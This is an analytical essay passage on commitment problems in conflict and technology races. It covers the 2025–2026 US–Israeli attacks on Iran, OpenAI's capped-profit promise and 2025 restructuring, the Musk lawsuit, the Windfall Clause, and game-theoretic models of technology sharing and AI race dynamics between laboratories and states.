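Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in a much larger campaign, which killed Khamenei and about 40 other senior officials, according to Babel's *Reuters*. Iran attacked Israel and Arab countries that host American bases. Tanker traffic stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil exports had passed.

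A ceasefire in April and a memorandum signed in June both broke down, and strikes resumed in early July. The preliminary deal came after 15 weeks of war and thousands of deaths, according to The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). El Cronista's *23 US troops dead, 865 wounded* reported that more than half of the American wounded were hit after 7 July. According to NDTV's *Iran War Has Cost Over $48 Billion*, American military spending on the war had reached $48.3 billion by 13 November, excluding damage to American bases and to the world economy. For comparison, the IAEA estimated the cost of verifying the 2015 deal and related inspections at €10.4 million a year. That excludes sanctions relief, which was the larger concession and the part that the deal's critics disliked.

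Iran has suffered heavily too. Prices in October were 89 per cent higher than a year earlier, and food prices were 112 per cent higher, according to Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). The United States has blockaded Iranian ports, Iran still obstructs the strait, and in early December 2026 Trump said that the United States no longer needed a deal. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that Qatar was still trying to revive talks.

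In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). Western governments said in a joint statement that no technical or safety reason kept inspectors out (UK government, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency had already blamed the attacks for the situation (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). In November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

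### Two standards for one decision

Advocates of both wars compared the worst result of waiting with the result they expected from attacking. On Iraq, they warned that waiting could end in a nuclear attack, but expected a short campaign and a grateful population if the US invaded. In 2026, Trump predicted that the war with Iran would be brief, according to Khaleej Times' *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (2026).

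Cheney's rule shows how much the mixture can distort a choice. Suppose a nuclear attack would be a loss of 1,000, a war has an expected loss of 20, and the chance of a nuclear attack without the war is 1 per cent. The expected loss from waiting is 10, so waiting is better. Treating the 1 per cent as a certainty raises that loss to 1,000, and waiting appears fifty times worse than war. But if the enemy might keep a weapon through the war, or get one afterwards, the worst outcome of attacking is a loss of 1,000 plus the losses from the war. A planner who looked only at worst outcomes would then prefer to wait. To justify the war, he would need to show that it would remove the danger, and a 1 per cent suspicion is not evidence of that.

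The strongest case for the June 2025 strikes avoids this error. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig made an early version of it in *Time to Attack Iran* (2012), calling a strike the least bad option. He argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would be a danger for decades and that nobody could reverse it. In his view, an attack would also be risky, but the attacker could limit the damage by hitting only nuclear sites and making clear that it did not seek to overthrow the government.

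A defender of the 2025 strikes could add that Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence and weakened its ally Hezbollah. Military planners could therefore put a firm lower limit on the chance of hitting the plants, and they turned out to be right. The retaliation was also limited. Inspectors had measured Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, whereas Iraq's suspected programme did not exist. Even a delay of a year or two may be valuable if it allows time for the government to change or negotiations to succeed. Iran's conduct in 2026 also supports the fear behind the strikes, because a state that can close a vital strait with mines and drones would be harder to resist if it had nuclear weapons too.

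The argument is serious and may be right about the value of delay, but it is weak on what counts as success. The planners could be confident of hitting buildings, but not as confident of destroying the uranium, which Iran's foreign minister had promised on the first day to protect with "special measures". In the worst case, the operation might leave Iran with material for ten bombs, no inspectors and a stronger motive to use that material. Much of this has happened, although no public evidence shows that Iran has built a weapon. The war of 2026 also fails Kroenig's condition of limited aims, because it began with the killing of Iran's leader, whose decree Iran had cited as its reason for not wanting a bomb.

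### What preventive attacks have achieved before

Silverstone told the Carnegie Council that he had studied preventive attacks over 2,500 years, starting with the war between Athens and Sparta. He describes a "preventive war paradox", in which the attacker often wins the battle but provokes hostility and a desire for revenge that put it in greater danger than the threat it feared. He found that only two attackers, Rome and Israel, escaped a backlash. Rome destroyed Carthage completely. Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear site in 2007, then quietly told President Bashar al-Assad that it would stay silent if he did, and Assad, who was much weaker, let the matter drop.

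The finding is suggestive, but a count of backlashes cannot settle the question. States attack rivals they already have reason to fear, so some of the later violence would probably have happened anyway, and no one can observe what the programmes would have become without the attacks. Syria is the clearest example in favour of attack, because Islamic State took control of the area where the reactor had stood a few years after it was destroyed.

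The Israeli raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 had a more mixed result. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Its defeat in 1991 ended that programme, with the help of inspectors who spent years finding and dismantling what the bombing had missed. Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025 were both heavily bombed, but only Iraq had to let inspectors in, which may be the most important difference for their nuclear programmes.

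Silverstone is less critical of covert sabotage. He praises Stuxnet, a computer virus that Israel and the United States used to destroy Iranian centrifuges, arguing that quiet measures have a different political effect from open violence. That is plausible for Stuxnet, but not for every case. After an explosion at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, in April 2021, Iran blamed Israel and announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time.

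Jonathan Kirshner objects to the estimates themselves. In *Classical Realism in World Politics*, Kirshner (2023) argues that to choose war, "even when wise", is to "plunge headlong into radical uncertainty". He disputes Fearon's premise that rational governments with the same information will agree on the odds. In his view, experts disagree because they hold different theories of how the world works, and more information does not settle their disagreement. If he is right, the expected cost of war is also a guess, and a government that doubts its estimate of the chance that a rival will cheat has little reason to trust its estimate of that cost.

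Kirshner thinks that Britain's appeasement of Hitler was a catastrophe, and that if war had to come, Britain and France would have done better to fight in 1938 than in 1939, so he is not arguing for inaction. Silverstone defends Britain's refusal to support a French attack in March 1936, when Hitler moved troops into the demilitarised Rhineland. He argues that British leaders did not know what Hitler would do and believed that an attack would guarantee another great war.

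The two judgements are compatible. By September 1938 Hitler was openly threatening Czechoslovakia, so fighting would have meant defending a country that faced attack within days, whereas in 1936 Britain would have been fighting over what Germany might do later. France, which shared a border with Germany, was ready to act in 1936 if Britain agreed. Britain, separated from the German army by the Channel, preferred to wait.

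## OpenAI's promise to share the gains of advanced AI

A company's promise should be easier to enforce than a state's, because courts can hold a company to its word. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known promise to share the gains of AI. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it later promised to hand over all profits above a fixed limit. In October 2025 it replaced that limit with an ordinary shareholding. Many of its founders' emails, which became public because one founder sued the others, show how distrust can lead to a race even among people with similar aims.

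### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

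Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI essentially arose from an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. He said Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding purpose, so he had reason to stress that purpose. But Altman's email, written nine years before the lawsuit, supports the main point.

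The founders had other aims too. In June 2015 Altman wrote of using the first general AI for "individual empowerment". That November, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group, so that people would talk about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. Fear of Google best explains why they built a competing laboratory instead of funding safety research or trying to influence an existing laboratory.

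Google had not offered OpenAI's founders a share of anything, so they had no settlement to weigh against racing. In that position, even a cautious laggard has reason to race if it has any firm chance of winning, unless racing adds costs or dangers of its own. Altman's premise that AI was coming anyway removed most of those dangers, since it implied that a disaster would be about as likely without OpenAI. This premise was the weakest part of the argument, because a well-funded new rival could make Google hurry.

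### Fear of control by a founder

According to OpenAI, its founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They discussed creating a for-profit company but soon disagreed about who would control it. On 20 September Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared an AI dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and argued against a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

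They also had doubts about Altman. They told him they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI. Sutskever and Brockman still judged the plan by what it would allow, which is close to worst-case reasoning, though they also cited his conduct in the negotiations as evidence. They could refuse the plan because Musk did not yet have the power they feared.

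Musk replied the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI until it committed to staying a nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool who was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup" (Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange). He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and left when he failed to gain control of it.

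### The Charter and the profit cap

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI commits to use any influence over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all", and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first. The wording covers subordination as well as expropriation, but it specifies no amount, date or recipient.

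Another clause was meant to prevent a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, and the Charter names nobody else to judge whether a project qualified.

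The promise became more exact in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. Only board members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

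The 100-fold figure applied only to the first round. OpenAI expected later caps to be lower, but negotiated each one with the investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was by then in single digits. In 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025, enough to raise it about sixfold in a decade. In its first announcement, OpenAI had also reserved the right to make changes, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

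### What replaced the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. Under the final version, which took effect on 28 October 2025, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

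According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. All shares now rise in value together, without a cap. The foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many shares the foundation would receive.

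Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion in total (OpenAI has not disclosed the real figure). Comparing the old and new terms on this assumption leaves out the warrant and the nonprofit's earlier ordinary stake, reportedly about 2 per cent.

| Total value eventually shared out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26 per cent |
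|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

A foundation that followed maxmin expected utility might well have accepted the exchange, because OpenAI might turn out to be only moderately successful, in which case the cap would yield nothing. But the founders had designed the cap for the case in the bottom row, where the change costs the public $6.4 trillion, or about $800 for every person alive.

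The attorneys general attached conditions, mostly about control and safety. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and may remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. By October 2026, at least two foundation directors, including that chair, were to serve only on the foundation's board.

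The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI also requires annual public reports on progress towards the mission. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, and the San Francisco Superior Court will settle disputes. The foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement requires the foundation to spend a set amount or to spread its money among countries.

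### The case for the change and the case against it

OpenAI's main reason for the new structure was the need to raise money. It had created the capped company in 2019 because it needed billions for computing power and staff, and it said in September 2025 that the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required. The argument is plausible, since investors could buy uncapped shares in rival laboratories. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, also wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The foundation has announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

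A foundation that can sell shares early relies less on OpenAI's later goodwill, which is an advantage for the beneficiaries. Under the cap, they depended on a payment that might have come only when OpenAI was extremely powerful.

In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a group of former staff and legal advocates called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. They regretted that the mission takes priority only in safety and security decisions, and not in others, such as lobbying. The old structure had also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, but neither restriction survived. The group also worried that the warrant rewards fast growth, which could bias the foundation towards releasing models early.

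In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi was harsher, arguing that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's profits and surrendered much of them. He compared the improvement on the first plan to a mugger settling for half of the victim's money. The old caps and the warrant's terms remain secret, which makes it hard to establish how much the nonprofit lost and gives the public a reason to doubt the bargain.

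The foundation's control may be weaker than it appears, because all but one of its directors initially sat on the company's board too. The critic Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Within days he was back, and new directors had replaced most of those who had removed him.

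### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued it, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" and enriched themselves unjustly. He asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove both men from their posts and reverse the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). According to the Daily Journal, his lawyer compared the change to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

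On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that a claim under competition law remained undecided.

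OpenAI's lawyers had called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, because Musk had founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. He may have had both that motive and a sound complaint. The time limit for suing was a problem for him, as it would be for any beneficiary when an organization changes gradually. The jury concluded that he knew of the relevant conduct as early as 2021, while Musk told the court that suspecting someone might steal a car differs from seeing it stolen. A donor may have no breach to prove when suspicion first arises, and may miss the deadline by waiting for proof.

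### Who can hold OpenAI to its promise

Humanity cannot sue. In Delaware's account, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

| Party | Power over OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's directors | Appoint and remove the company's directors, and halt releases | Most also sit on the company's board |
| The two attorneys general | Supervise the foundation and enforce the 2025 conditions in court | They act mainly through the foundation, and answer to the voters of two American states |
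| Donors | Sue, if a court accepts that their gifts created a charitable trust | Time limits and disputes over their right to sue |
| Other shareholders | Remove directors with a two-thirds majority of all shares, up to a third of the board in a year | They profit if the company puts returns first |
| People elsewhere | No direct power | They depend on officials they did not elect |

Musk's case shows how many obstacles a private plaintiff faces. Before the trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no right to bring the claim and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. At trial, the defence added that his donations were not specific enough to create a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The court did not have to settle that question because it found that Musk had sued too late. Few members of the public could afford a long trial, as Musk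 could.

The attorneys general are better placed, and they changed the plan. They had the most influence while OpenAI needed their consent, though they can still go to court. The memorandum also lists the jobs, tax revenue and headquarters that OpenAI would keep in California. These are proper concerns for a state official, but they could conflict with the interests of people in countries where OpenAI has no employees.

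### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford University, proposed a different kind of promise in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a binding commitment to donate part of any profits so large that it could hardly earn them without a transformative breakthrough in AI. Whether it owed anything would depend on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, and the rate would rise in bands, as with an income tax.

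If world output is $100 trillion and the company owes 1 per cent of any profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20 per cent of the next band, it would have to give away $209 billion of a $2 trillion profit. A company with an ordinary profit would owe nothing, so signing early would cost little and would bring goodwill and perhaps easier relations with governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors of a Delaware company could lawfully sign such a clause, because courts allow them wide discretion over donations that may benefit the business.

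A windfall clause would be enforceable only if someone with the right to sue wanted to use it. OpenAI's cap also rested on signed agreements, but the nonprofit was entitled to the excess, and its own board agreed to exchange that right. A windfall clause would need a recipient with separate directors, money for lawyers and no freedom to release the company from its obligation cheaply. It would also need a rule for dividing the money, which is a harder political question than collecting it.

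The definition of profit is another weak point, because a company could reinvest its earnings, move them to a subsidiary outside the contract, or use its best AI internally to gain influence that never appears in its accounts. Signing could make it harder for a company to raise money than for rivals that refused. The clause deals only with expropriation, so a company could pay in full and still dominate its beneficiaries. It also depends on courts remaining stronger than the company, which would be doubtful if the company had a decisive strategic advantage.

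It also might not slow a race, since in Tan's example even a guaranteed fifth of the prize is too little to stop a rival from rushing.

### Leaving to compete

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In a 2023 interview, Amodei said the group had believed that AI models would keep improving as developers added computing power, and that the models would also need separate work on safety.

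He has rejected the common explanation that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling AI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he pointed out that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue one's own with people one trusted. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders had to be trustworthy and sincere, because otherwise their staff were contributing to something bad.

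These are one side's recollections, given after the companies had become competitors, and ambition may have played a part. But they describe distrust of OpenAI's leaders more than fear of losing a promised payment. The founders had worked at OpenAI under the Charter, and its written promise did not make them trust the people who would interpret it.

Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier can set standards that others feel pressure to copy, which he calls a "race to the top". That may happen with safety practices, but another strong competitor also puts every laboratory under more time pressure. OpenAI entered the field to keep Google from developing advanced AI alone, and Anthropic and xAI followed, each founded by people who had left OpenAI. Each decision could have been reasonable on its own and still have made the race harder to stop.

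The Charter's clause on assisting a rival could have limited this. In April 2026, according to Index.vn, OpenAI published new principles that no longer mention stepping aside for another project. California's memorandum still requires the company to publish the Charter and to treat it as the principles for carrying out its mission. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the commitment is absent from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to be legally binding. Anthropic could not have relied on the clause anyway, because OpenAI's leaders, whom Anthropic's founders had chosen to leave, would have decided which rivals deserved help.

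## A proposal to share technology instead of paying a rival not to race

The promises made to Britain, Ukraine and OpenAI's beneficiaries all weakened once the promisor needed them less. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a bargain that keeps the leader dependent on the laggard's cooperation. The laggard stays out of one field of technology, and the leader shares other technical knowledge in return. If the sharing stops, the laggard is still close enough behind to start racing again.

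### How payments unravel

Stafford and Trager model a technology competition over time. Each side profits from its own new technology, but everyone bears the risks. A small example shows the logic, using illustrative numbers that are not theirs.

Two states are adding to their knowledge. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that one of them reaches a decisive milestone, so the average wait is ten years. The first state to reach it wins a prize worth 100. If the laggard doesn't race, the leader is certain to win. If the laggard races, it loses 15 from its research and accidents, and the leader loses 10 from those accidents.

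| Leader's lead | Laggard's chance of winning | Value of racing to the laggard | Value of racing if research also earns the laggard 20 | Cost to the leader if the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45 per cent | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 years | 30 per cent | 15 | 35 | 40 |
| 3 years | 20 per cent | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 4 years | 10 per cent | −5 | 15 | 20 |

Suppose the lead is two years and the laggard's research earns nothing along the way. A race is worth 15 to the laggard and 60 to the leader. If the leader paid the laggard 20 not to race, the laggard would have 20 and the leader 80, so both would gain.

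The difficulty is when to pay. A laggard paid in advance can still race, so the leader will want to pay at the end of each year of restraint. But the lead grows by a year for every year the laggard holds back. After two years the laggard is four years behind and would be worse off racing, so the leader can safely withhold the second payment. The laggard foresees this and will start racing when it is three years behind. The leader foresees that too, and has no reason to make even the first payment, because the laggard will race either way. The laggard therefore expects no payment and races immediately.

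This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe, except that here the laggard's own restraint causes the shift in power. The argument holds only if both sides foresee a time when the laggard's threat to race will no longer be credible. If the laggard would race however far behind it was, and its accidents would still hurt the leader, the leader would always have some reason to pay. Stafford and Trager claim only that sharing technology can work in cases where a promise of payment is not credible.

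### Why shared technology can last

Suppose the leader releases its two-year-old discoveries every year, so that its lead stays at two years. Each year, the laggard gains technology worth 4 and the leader loses 2.5 in advantage. The milestone is ten years away on average, so the laggard can expect to gain 40 in total and the leader to lose 25. A leader that stopped sharing would avoid losing 25 but provoke a race in which it lost 40. A laggard that broke the agreement would give up 40 for a race worth 15. The calculation is the same the following year, because neither the lead nor the average time to the milestone has changed.

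The bargain also leaves the laggard with more if the leader cheats. If the leader shared nothing in the first year, the laggard would be three years behind, and racing would still be worth 5. A laggard that follows maxmin expected utility would therefore accept if it was sure that the leader was at least 29 per cent likely to keep its word. If the laggard discovered the cheating only after two years, racing would be worthless and the threshold would be 38 per cent.

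Knowledge is also harder to take back than money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that a recipient of missile engineering knowledge can keep, use and spread what it learned from a single transfer. That protects the laggard against expropriation, but it also means the leader cannot undo a mistake.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of technological pre-eminence are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The table shows why, assuming research also earns the laggard 20 along the way, for example from selling ordinary products. A laggard one year behind then prefers racing, worth 50, to shared technology, worth 40. If the gap is two or three years, both sides prefer the bargain. If it is four years, the laggard would accept, but the leader would lose only 20 from a race and 25 from sharing, so it shares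 nothing and the laggard races.

A bigger prize can make agreement easier in this example, because it gives the leader more to lose. If the prize were worth only 20, the leader would never lose more than 19 from a race, so it would not share at any distance.

However, the bargain covers only the period before the milestone. The laggard gives up the technology that matters most, and once the leader has it, the laggard can no longer deter the leader by threatening to resume racing. Suppose that coming second means subordination, which the laggard values at −50. With research earnings included, a laggard two years behind now gets 0 from racing and −10 from accepting, so it races. Only a laggard three years behind still accepts. Sharing technology therefore protects much better against expropriation before the milestone than against subordination after it.

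### When neither side can see everything

Either side could cheat in secret, but Stafford and Trager show that the bargain does not require perfect monitoring by either party. In the example, a laggard might run a small hidden programme that costs 15 and has a 20 per cent chance of winning, while still collecting the shared technology. If nobody could catch it, cheating would be worth 45 to the laggard and honesty 40. But if the laggard would lose the technology when caught, honesty is the better choice whenever the chance of detection is above one in eight.

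The laggard cannot easily tell whether the leader is hiding discoveries. A fixed timetable for releases would help, since a missed release is easy to see. But a leader that had made no progress would look the same as one that was cheating, so bad luck alone could end the agreement.

Slow detection may be a more serious problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, also relies on the threat of a race to keep firms restrained. If one firm races at full speed while its rival keeps to a fraction g of that speed, and the rival finds out after a delay L, the racing firm gains a lead of L(1 − g). With a rival at half speed and a delay of six months, the lead is three months, which the rival may never make up. Outside evaluators working inside each firm could shorten the delay. But with any delay at all, both firms racing remains a possible outcome in the model,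 because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

### The nuclear bargain

The paper's title refers to the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries run them. Both tasks are part of the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article IV committed all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. The treaty offered help to states that agreed not to build a bomb, whereas Britain had regained access to American nuclear secrets in 1958 by building one.

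President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American and Soviet alliances also protected many countries that had no bomb. Members keep some leverage, because a state with reactors and trained engineers could leave the treaty on three months' notice and would be much better placed to start a weapons programme than a state without them.

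Critics of the treaty object mainly to that leverage. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the regime has done more harm than good. India, which never joined the treaty, made plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Kroenig, who later argued for striking Iran, found that states receiving sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment, were more likely to acquire the bomb.

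These findings may partly reflect which states ask for help, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian technology. Fuhrmann also found that treaty members were less likely to start weapons programmes, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons argued in 2020 that the prospect of nuclear assistance had persuaded some states to join. A reasonable reading is that aid makes a bomb easier to build, while membership makes a state less likely to try. The type of aid matters a great deal, because reactor fuel is far less help to a state building a bomb than an enrichment plant is.

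Grossi, the IAEA's head, takes a similar view of the regime as a whole. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, he conceded that it failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb but called it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

Another of the treaty's promises is much less well protected. Article VI commits the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but more than half a century later all of them still have their weapons. Civilian aid is ongoing and either side can interrupt it, whereas nobody has a ready way to punish slow disarmament short of leaving a treaty that benefits them in other ways.

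AI fits this precedent imperfectly. A country can run a nuclear power station without learning to design a warhead, but a general AI model may be useful for medicine, business and war at once. According to an article in Lawfare, sharing offers a way out of the race because a model is only code, which a leader can copy for a rival at almost no cost, so the rival can catch up instantly. But the leader would have to keep sharing until the race ended, and it would most want to withhold the model that made it dominant. Sharing everything would also remove the gap that, in Stafford and Trager's account, gives the laggard a reason to settle.

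Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider non-proliferation combined with norms of use the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent. But they think it is too soon to say whether the most feasible approach for AI would be this one, a verification-based regime or an international monopoly.

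### RAND's models of the race

RAND researchers have asked when rival states would restrain themselves without any exchange of technology. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop artificial general intelligence gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the added danger. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of still being first. Acceleration is always the better choice if

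(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the left side is 20. When the shared cost is below 20, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When the cost is above 20, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, so each country needs assurance that the other will hold back.

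The formula also shows the possible effect of a benefit-sharing settlement. If the winner handed over 30, A would fall to 70 and B would rise to 50, so a shared cost above 5 would make restraint stable. If the countries thought the winner had only a 50% chance of paying, the cost would have to exceed 12.5.

Abraham and colleagues also let the choice repeat until one country develops general AI. Suppose that c is 10 and that each country earns 6 a round if both hold back, 5 if both accelerate, and 8 if it accelerates alone. Once one accelerates, both do so in every later round. When each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing general AI, restraint is worth 114 and cheating 99.7. When the chance is 50 per cent, restraint is worth 66 and cheating 66.5. Technology sharing could raise the return from restraint, and an increase from 6 to 7 a round would make restraint better again, by 67 to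 66.5.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. Its model of the United States and China starts with a single decision in which cooperation brings the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Adding repeated play, destabilising "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative dangers, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

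Repeated interaction can sustain restraint in one RAND model, by Abraham and colleagues, but worsens competition in the other, by Root. In both, a large shared danger can change the incentives. It does not in Tan's model, where the race is already under way and the danger is the same whoever wins. A state's view of cooperation should therefore depend on whether it thinks its own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely. These models take the size of the danger as given, so they cannot show that the United States and China are in a situation that favors cooperation.

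### What current proposals leave the laggard

Writers on benefit-sharing have mostly had poorer countries in mind, many of which have no advanced AI programme to give up. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) lists economic development and technological self-determination among the reasons for sharing. In their summary of the report, they describe three approaches, in which countries share resources, access or profits. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that current trends could exclude billions of people from the gains.

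*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, treats benefits as something to trade for restraint. It distinguishes benefit-sharing, which barely changes the balance of power between giver and recipient, from power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient. It suggests that China would probably not give up its most advanced AI work for benefits alone, since the United States could later withdraw the benefits and keep the technology.

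How much leverage a laggard keeps depends mainly on what the leader shares.

| What the leader shares | What the laggard can do if the leader stops |
|---|---|
| Profits or aid | Race again, if it has kept a programme, but from further behind |
| Access to a model on the leader's computers | Very little, since the leader can cut off access at any time |
| A copy of an older model, or the methods behind it | Keep using it and build on it |
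| Advanced chips | Use the chips it already has until they are out of date |
| A say in how the leader deploys its best systems | Object, but overrule the leader only if the leader accepts the vote |

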